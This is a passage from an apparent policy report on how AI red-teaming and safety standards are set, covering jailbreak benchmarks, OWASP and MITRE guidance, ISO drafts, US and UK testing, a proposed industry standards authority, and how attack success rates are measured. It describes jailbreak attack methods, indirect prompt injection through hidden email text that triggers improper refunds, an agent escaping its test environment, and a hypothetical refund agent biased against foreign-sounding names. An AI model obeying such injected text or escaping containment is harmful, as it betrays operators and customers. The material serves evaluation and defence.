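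The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report compares only member firms, although an earlier Forum report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, presents its account of industry practice as a "field-wide perspective". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with published policies. The cyber report covers only six of them, leaving out NVIDIA, xAI and Cohere, among others. It describes the six companies' policies but does not require them to change anything, and each company still applies its own.

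### AILuminate

MLCommons is a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits that first became known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for machine-learning hardware. In December 2024, it launched version 1.0 of AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chat models. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe an open development process in *AILuminate*. MLCommons still invites newcomers to its working groups, which meet at two different times to suit members around the world.

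The benchmark covers twelve hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy breaches and intellectual property breaches. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law, are contextual, because the same reply may be harmful in one product and acceptable in another.

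MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts for each language. It publishes about half of them so developers can practise, and keeps 12,000 private for the official test so nobody can train a model on the exact prompts. The system under test receives one message and gives one reply. A group of evaluator models, which MLCommons built from open safety classifiers and tuned further, then judges whether each reply breaks the benchmark's written standard.

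The share of violating replies determines the grade. The top grade has a fixed limit, and the other four depend on a comparison with a reference system. The cut-offs in the last column come from the results page of the jailbreak version, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Rule | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference system | Above 46.3% |
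| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Excellent | Below a fixed limit | Below 0.1% |

These figures imply that the reference system breaks the standard in about 15.4 per cent of its replies (46.3 ÷ 3). A system can therefore earn a "Good" while giving a harmful answer to more than one prompt in five. "Good" means roughly "as good as the reference", which a buyer who saw only the grade might not realise. If MLCommons later chose a safer reference system, an unchanged model could drop a grade.

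The top grade, Excellent, allows a system at most 11 violations in 12,000 replies, so errors by the evaluator models alone could keep a system from earning it. If those models wrongly flagged one safe reply in 500, a flawless system would appear to have about 24 violations and miss the grade. No system has earned an Excellent in either the original benchmark or the jailbreak version. Judging errors may be part of the reason, but the systems may also actually exceed the limit.

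### What the jailbreak version found

The jailbreak benchmark uses the same hazard categories, judging method and grades, but wraps the prompts in attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. MLCommons gives each system one grade without the attacks and another with them. The difference between the two grades shows how much less safe the system is under attack.

MLCommons tested 39 systems with text prompts, and 35 of them received a lower grade under attack. Of those, 29 fell by one grade and six by two. Five of the six went from Good to Poor, and the other went from Very Good to Fair. The only other two systems rated Very Good without attacks must have fallen to Good, since no system scored better than Good under attack.

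Grades are a coarse measure of the damage. A system would lose a grade if its violations rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per cent, but not if they rose from 7.8 to 23 per cent. The underlying percentages would show whether the four systems that kept their grades resisted the attacks well or became much worse without reaching a cut-off.

MLCommons withheld the systems' names, following its policy for benchmarks still in development, and keeps the attack texts secret to prevent misuse. The published results therefore show that jailbreaks weaken most systems, but they don't help buyers choose a supplier. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, named the models it tested in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four leading models under the same conditions, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks,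 and ranked them. Buyers can use this ranking to compare models, though it covers far fewer systems and hazards than the MLCommons benchmark.

According to MLCommons' FAQ, the jailbreak benchmark also works only in English, covers only single exchanges, and has judging errors too frequent for high-stakes decisions. Yet MLCommons recommends the results as evidence for audits of how a company manages AI in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. An auditor could reasonably use the benchmark to check whether a company's system is improving, but a decision to grant or refuse a certificate may well be high-stakes, and MLCommons warns against relying on the benchmark for such decisions.

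MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5 as a draft. Language coverage has also grown more slowly than planned. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that, at the 2024 launch, the consortium intended to start adding French, Chinese and Hindi in 2025, but Hindi was still in development in June 2026.

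For the shop with the refund agent, AILuminate would be most useful for choosing the model behind the agent. It tests general chat systems, without an order database or a refund tool. It also leaves out bias, because testing for bias requires longer or repeated interactions, so it would not reveal that the agent rejects more claims from customers with foreign-sounding names. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a separate group working on a standard for AI agents, which would come closer to what the shop needs.

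### Shared procedures and a shared vocabulary

OWASP, the security foundation whose list of risks garak can use, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. Volunteers wrote it, many of them from security companies, and it is free to download. The guide divides testing into four areas: the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure, and behaviour in use. At the shop, testers would first check whether the model agrees to improper refunds, then whether the email filter stops hidden instructions. They would then look for ways into the order database, and finally observe what happens when staff and customers rely on the agent's replies.

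The OWASP guide is broader than AILuminate but much less exact. Two teams could follow it faithfully and write entirely different attacks, because OWASP supplies neither a fixed set of prompts nor a grade. This flexibility makes the guide easier to apply to an unusual product such as the refund agent. But when a team says it "followed the OWASP guide", readers learn little about how hard anyone tried to break the system.

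MITRE ATLAS supplies a vocabulary for describing attacks. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, developed it from a catalogue it released in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and other companies. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). It also includes case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations. A tester who finds that white text in an email can trigger a refund would record it as indirect prompt injection, and a security team elsewhere could look up the same entry.

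MITRE's staff maintain the ATLAS catalogue, so they can add a technique without waiting for an international vote. Companies contribute much of the evidence. However, ATLAS does not specify how often a tester should try a technique or how many successes are acceptable. Microsoft can map its findings to ATLAS and still keep its own rules for severity.

### National delegations and formal standards

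Formal standards take longer to develop and need agreement from more people. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, run a joint subcommittee on AI that is producing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems. Part 2 gives an overview of testing, Part 3 covers verification and validation, and Part 7 is a planned technical specification on red teaming.

A specification like Part 7 begins with a proposal from a national body, such as Britain's BSI or Germany's DIN. If enough countries support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. National committees then send the group their members' comments, and the group revises the text. A technical specification needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the subcommittee's participating countries. A full international standard goes to a wider ballot, where no more than a quarter of the votes may be against it. ISO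 uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, such as red teaming.

Each country has one vote, but company staff often do much of the work of preparing for it. National committees draw members from businesses, universities, public bodies and consumer groups. Experts in an ISO working group formally act in a personal capacity, though their employers usually pay for their time and travel. Suppose a cloud company wants Part 7 to treat partial compliance with a harmful request as a failed attack. Its employees in London and Munich can propose this through the British and German committees, so two countries could make the same request even though the company has no vote.

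In Europe, these texts can have legal consequences. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting them. If the Commission accepts such a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may still prove compliance in another way, but following the standard is usually simpler and cheaper. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt international texts, so a definition agreed in an ISO working group could later matter to a European regulator.

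This legal effect gives companies a stronger reason to send people to JTC 21 than to an OWASP working group. A loose definition in a European standard could make it easier for a product to satisfy the law, while one in OWASP's guide would weaken a voluntary test.

### Government guidance and company help

Government institutes can write a text without outsiders voting on it, but most still ask companies for help. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the drafting was led by NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

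A task group from a NIST consortium, whose members include AI companies, commented on the text. One practice is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. This matters to red teams because a test can cause harm, for instance if the copy of the refund agent emails real customers.

Companies also build tests for the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemical processes that could produce either useful or dangerous substances. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, created it with CAISI. The roughly 30 advanced models that Scale tested answered about half the questions accurately, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the data private so that models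 cannot be trained on the questions. CAISI gains a specialised test, but a supplier to AI developers helped to decide what it measures.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a wider programme on 12 October 2026. It explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear during development as well as after release. AISI plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

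The institute has an incentive to write practices that developers will accept, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Access can also depend on another government. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recalls reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. However, three years of testing developers' models have given the institute technical knowledge that few other public bodies have.

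### The US hacking tests

The US government's framework for testing models' hacking ability is the least public of these texts. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

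An official announced on 3 August that the White House's voluntary AI testing framework was complete. The White House did not release the document, disclose the metrics or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework* reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the government planned to discuss the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers the next day. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

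It makes sense to keep parts of such a test secret, because detailed hacking tasks could help attackers and developers could train their models on them. AILuminate keeps its official prompts private but publishes its hazard categories, grading rules and cut-offs. The US agencies could similarly withhold the tasks and explain who runs the test, which kinds of attack it covers and how they report the results. Without that information, an outsider who hears that a model has completed the government's tests cannot tell what the model was able to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely out of trust in institutions.

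A voluntary agreement can still contain commitments that are easy to check. Companies that signed a separate White House accord on AI safety agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. After that date, anyone can ask whether a company has done so, which is a more precise question than outsiders can ask about the hacking tests.

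### Speed, consent and technical detail

The agencies met their 60-day deadline, but they needed no agreement from the public, other countries or independent researchers. ISO normally allows its projects 18 to 36 months, partly because each national committee needs time to read and comment on a draft. In that time, developers may release several generations of models. The Forum dates its comparison of thresholds to a single month because members can revise their policies at any time.

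Standards tend to contain less technical detail when more parties must agree on them. Even six companies could agree on "significant" help to attackers only by leaving the word undefined. Dozens of countries would probably find it easier to agree on what a red-team report must contain than on how many improper refunds are acceptable. A common reporting format would still help the shop, which could then require every supplier to report its failed attacks.

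AILuminate shows that an open group can produce a detailed test if it keeps the scope narrow. Its contributors agreed on hazards, prompts, a judge and numerical grades for single exchanges with a chat model. They left out long conversations and tool use, where harm depends more on the product. The delays to the jailbreak version suggest that even this narrower task takes time.

A sensible division of labour would put terms, roles and reporting duties, which change slowly, into formal standards and leave attacks and test data to groups that can update them every few months. A standard could require testers to use current attacks without listing them. UK AISI's plan to develop practices with industry before they reach the standards bodies fits this arrangement. However, by the time national delegations see a practice, companies may have already built their products around it and may resist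 changes.

### How much weight companies carry

Companies are well represented in the committees for which figures exist. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that people from companies and consultancies held 55 per cent of the 143 places on the JTC 21 committee. Authorship gives a rough indication of company involvement in the open consortia. Goel, Parrish and colleagues' *AILuminate Security*, the white paper on the jailbreak benchmark, lists at least 31 affiliations. Six of its first twenty names share the affiliation of the lead author, James Goel, who works for the chip maker Qualcomm. Leon Derczynski, the lead author of NVIDIA's *garak*, is also among the first twenty.

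The usual argument for including company staff is that committees need people who understand the technology, and many of them work for companies. The Forum's cyber report supports this, since its most useful passages describe problems testers meet when running evaluations. Excluding company staff would probably produce worse standards. But others, such as consumer advocates and fraud investigators, often know more than developers about how people use the models, and they are less likely to have an employer who will pay for years of meetings.

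Comparing drafts, as with the US order, also shows more about who changed the text than counting seats, which reveals little. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The change went in the direction industry wanted, although other considerations may also have influenced it. For Part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, the equivalent evidence would be a record of which comments the drafters accepted and who employed the commenters.

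Tests written with industry help do not always produce flattering results. Company staff helped to write a jailbreak benchmark on which most systems lost at least one grade and none scored better than Good. However, the published results do not name the systems, so customers cannot use them to question a company about a Poor grade.

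## The proposal for a standards authority run by AI companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write safety standards for developers of the most advanced AI models. All three already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which compares its members' policies but leaves each company to apply its own. The authority would set common rules for testing, for reporting incidents and for the auditors who check the companies' work. As of 4 December 2026, the companies had not announced its launch.

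### How a public regulator became a private plan

The idea began as a proposal in Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The paper modeled the organization partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US stockbrokers.

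The proposal attracted wider attention on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain was probably only a few years away. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of deception and of dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Independent members would hold a majority on the authority's board, and the authority could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

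*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the notice period as at least 30 days. The difference matters because "up to 30 days" would let a company hand over a model the day before release.

Companies had a practical reason to want a regulator. In June, the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger regulator than Hassabis did. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he favoured a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day.

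The Trump administration considered the weaker version. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, though the two explanations could both be true.

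The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved. That is difficult because Meta and Nvidia are among the proposal's opponents.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according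 to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### What the authority would do

According to The Information's account, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would support outside organisations that test models before release. The companies have not explained what form this support would take. It could be money, computing time or access to models, any of which would give the authority some influence over what the testers do.

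The authority would also write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. These would need to specify what counts as an incident, how soon a developer must report it and who receives the report. Without a shared definition, if an agent gets out of its test environment but does no damage, one company might record a near miss and another an ordinary software bug, so their incident totals couldn't be compared.

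A third function is to define how companies' voluntary safety promises should work in practice. For example, a developer might promise to test its models for serious cyber risks. To make that promise testable, the authority would have to specify which version of the model testers receive, how long they have, how many attempts they make and which result would delay the release. It would also have to define what counts as "significant" help to attackers, which the Frontier Model Forum did not do. Otherwise, each auditor would have to decide.

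The authority would also set qualifications for independent auditors. It could, for example, require technical skills or limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer. But according to Reuters, the White House accord's deadline for hiring external auditors is the end of 2026, so the three companies may choose auditors before the authority decides who qualifies.

### What remains undecided

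The working group has not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, already tests advanced models, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. It has also had trouble keeping a leader. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months. More testing would be welcome, but an authority that wrote the standards and ran the tests would be examining the companies that created it. If it and CAISI disagreed about a model, someone would also have to decide whose result counted.

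Membership is also undecided. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority would write.

Google's white paper suggests that the rules first cover any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A test of ability would later replace this threshold, based on whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This test is more closely tied to the danger, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew whether its developer had to submit it for testing.

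In either case, the rules would not cover the shop with the refund agent, though they might cover its model supplier. Even if the supplier passed every test, the shop would learn little about refund fraud, because the proposed tests concern much larger dangers.

For chief executive of the authority, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not approached everyone on its lists. Christiano would bring unusual expertise, but also ties to a company that the authority was supposed to hold to its standards.

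The Information, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed the work on a standards body, but not the reported name, functions or date. An announcement from one of the companies or the authority's published rules would help verify any claim that it is already operating.

### How much of FINRA is in the plan

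FINRA gets its powers from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to let an association of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate its members. With few exceptions, firms that buy and sell securities for the public must join FINRA. It writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and funds its work with its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally cannot stay in business as a broker. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

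| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July plan | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Federal statute | None at first; legal requirements could follow | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary testing at first, then a condition of US release | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
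| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal body | None |

According to reports so far, the proposed authority would have none of the four features that give FINRA its power. A company that disliked a test result could ignore it or leave. Hassabis told Axios that developers would value the prestige of having a model tested as "frontier". That might persuade a company to submit a model it expects to pass, but it is a much weaker reason to delay releasing a model that has failed. Large customers or insurers could add pressure by insisting that AI companies follow the standards, but nobody has announced such a requirement.

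Congress would probably have to act before the authority could become a real equivalent of FINRA. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate work to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Google's white paper, however, also cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees. NERC would be a useful precedent for AI because its rules protect the public from power failures rather than investors from dishonest brokers, but it too depends on a statute.

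Even with these powers, FINRA has critics. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA gave no firm this label in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault with regulators. But it based its count on public records of complaints, regulatory events and brokers' past employers, which others can check.

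FINRA also publishes disciplinary records, so investors can look up a broker before hiring one. Google's white paper proposes that auditors send their final reports to the regulator confidentially, after the company has had a chance to correct any problems. The regulator could withhold the details of unfixed flaws and still publish the names of companies that failed an audit.

### The case for self-regulation

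Google argues that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries to attract people who understand advanced models. Its staff could also hold security clearances, which they would need for some tests of weapons-related knowledge. Hassabis adds that large-scale testing requires a lot of computing power. These are good reasons to make companies pay for the organisation, but not necessarily to let them run it. For example, drug makers' fees fund much of the review work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which is still a government agency.

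Supporters also expect a private body to move faster. Three companies can agree on a test sooner than ISO's national committees, and Hassabis wanted the new body in operation before the end of 2026. But this advantage comes partly from leaving people out, so it shrinks the more the authority consults open-model developers, customers and foreign governments.

The most persuasive argument for the proposal is that no public regulator is about to do this work. Congress has moved slowly and the White House has stopped pushing its own plan. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration would accept. Common incident reports and qualified auditors would improve on each company setting its own rules, and a later government could adopt the standards.

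Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Fortune that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits. Without such a roadmap, companies could point to the authority as a reason for Congress to do nothing. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem.

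### Who writes the rules and who can afford them

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so it would gain from looser rules. But it has also published its own safety policy, which makes it harder to dismiss Gomez as an opponent of any standard.

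Safety testing has fixed costs that are harder for small developers to bear. If staff, tests and an audit cost $10 million a year, compliance would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and 25 per cent at one with $40 million. The smaller company might stop developing advanced models or sell itself to a larger one. The authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue and exempt models below a certain level of ability. Leaving smaller developers out of the first round would also spare them the expense, but they could later have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

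Open models would also automatically fail a standard written around closed products if it required developers to watch for suspicious accounts or withdraw a model after a serious incident. A developer can do neither once people have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers.

That would sometimes be fair. If an open model could help someone build a biological weapon, it would be dangerous that nobody could withdraw it. Hassabis warned that such abilities could appear in open models within 18 months, and his plan would apply to open and closed models from every country. An industry body without legal force could not ensure that. Kahn notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is almost as good as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If companies like Moonshot stayed out, the authority could raise costs for its members without controlling some of the models that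 worry them.

The three companies would also influence which harms the standards cover. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's proposal would create a special regulator for national-security risks but leave more familiar harms mostly to existing law. This division is defensible because a weapons expert has little to add on discriminatory refunds. But the independent board majority that Hassabis proposed would be a better safeguard if those members could add subjects the companies left out. No report has established whether the private version would keep that majority.

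### The antitrust question

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared form for incident reports is unlikely to cause legal problems, but a promise by three leading developers to delay their models could limit what customers can buy. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety standards, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or trying to keep competitors out.

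Parts of the companies' proposals would make it harder for the founders to write rules in their own favour. Amodei's waiver would cover only safety coordination, and Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and seats for open-source representatives. The limits of the waiver would still be unclear, though, because a company can describe almost any delay or technical requirement as a safety measure.

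Whether antitrust law applies can also depend on government supervision, as in two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wire connections to two outside dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Court held that antitrust law applied. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commission rates because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. A private AI authority that excluded a developer or coordinated a slowdown would have no government agency supervising it in this way.

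A waiver could reduce the risk to competition by allowing companies to share test methods, incident reports and information about attacks, while leaving each company to decide when to release a model. That would cover most of the authority's reported functions, but not the industry-wide slowdown in Hassabis's July plan. For that, the companies would need a government body that could approve the slowdown, hear objections from competitors and end it.

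## When two red-team results can be compared

A standards authority setting a pass mark, or a shop choosing between two suppliers, needs scores that mean the same thing whoever reports them. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). If one supplier reports an ASR of 2 per cent for its model and another reports 8 per cent, the first model may be safer, or the suppliers may have allowed different numbers of attempts, used different judges or tested different kinds of request.

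*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two red-team results can be compared. All six authors work at Microsoft, so this criticism of a common industry measure comes from inside the industry. The paper starts with an analogy to clinical trials. Researchers count how many patients in a trial survive for three years in order to estimate the survival rate for patients in general. That wider rate is the estimand, the quantity the trial is meant to estimate. Similarly, a red team counts successes among its own attacks, but a buyer wants to know how the system will cope with attackers in general.

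Two attack success rates can show which system is safer if they meet two conditions. They must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and they must measure those quantities accurately, which it calls measurement validity. Comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would lack conceptual coherence. Comparing two hospitals when one of them keeps poor records of deaths would lack measurement validity. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance but solve neither problem.

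To say what an attack success rate (ASR) estimates, a team has to write down what counts as a successful attack, which harmful goals the test prompts represent, and the test conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. For the refund agent, the ASR might estimate how often a customer who sends up to 50 emails gets a refund that the policy forbids, across the kinds of fraud the shop faces. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave such definitions vague, and that the accompanying code often omits the ASR calculation.

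### The number of attempts

An attack success rate (ASR) usually counts goals achieved rather than single attacks, so if a fraudster sends 50 emails and one succeeds, the goal counts as achieved.

Suppose each try has a probability p of success, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

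1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in ten tries, 40 per cent in 50 and 98 per cent in 392.

A study by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, shows why the last figure matters. It compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, Generation Exploitation, keeps the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 for each prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. The other attack, GCG, used 500 steps to search for a string of characters to add to the prompt, then generated one reply with the final string.

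Huang and colleagues concluded that their method, Generation Exploitation, was more effective than GCG after it scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. But 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while 0.31 is the chance that a single reply is. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from its intermediate steps.

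Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings mattered. Using the same 100 prompts, they collected 49 replies at each setting from two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random.

More randomness in a model's responses can leave the success rate for a single try unchanged while raising the rate over repeated tries. Suppose that with little randomness, two of ten prompts always succeed and eight never do, while with more randomness, each of the ten succeeds one time in five. The average success rate for a single try is 20 per cent in both cases. After 49 tries of each prompt, the share of prompts that have succeeded at least once is still 20 per cent with little randomness, but almost 100 per cent with more.

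Extra tries can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. A study by Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per goal but sending the plain prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain prompts scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and reached 0.83. The best jailbreak in Chu's study scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Still, anyone who presents a new attack with many tries should first show that it works better than repeating the plain prompts.

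The formula cannot convert a published score for one attempt into a score for many, so a tester who wants the score for 100 attempts has to make 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an Anthropic model on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Putting 4.7 per cent into the formula gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100. The real figures are lower because the chance of success differs between scenarios. Attackers soon break the weak ones, and further attempts on the strong ones mostly fail.

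### Errors by the judge

Suppose two teams make the same number of attempts and send the same prompts. Their scores may still differ because the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for a test with one try per goal:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

E(ASR) is the score the test would report on average. α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes.

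In the paper's example, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time (α = 0.5), and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each. But the average reported scores are 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates below, shown for 1,000 attacks on each system, are one combination that produces these scores.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts | 380 of 500 (TPR 0.76) | 450 of 500 (TPR 0.90) |
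| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 80 of 500 (FPR 0.16) | 150 of 500 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A buyer would choose System A, although the two are equally unsafe. Publishing the judge's TPR and FPR for each system would let the buyer see this, because the formula can be solved for α: α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR). This gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not help, since it is the same for both.

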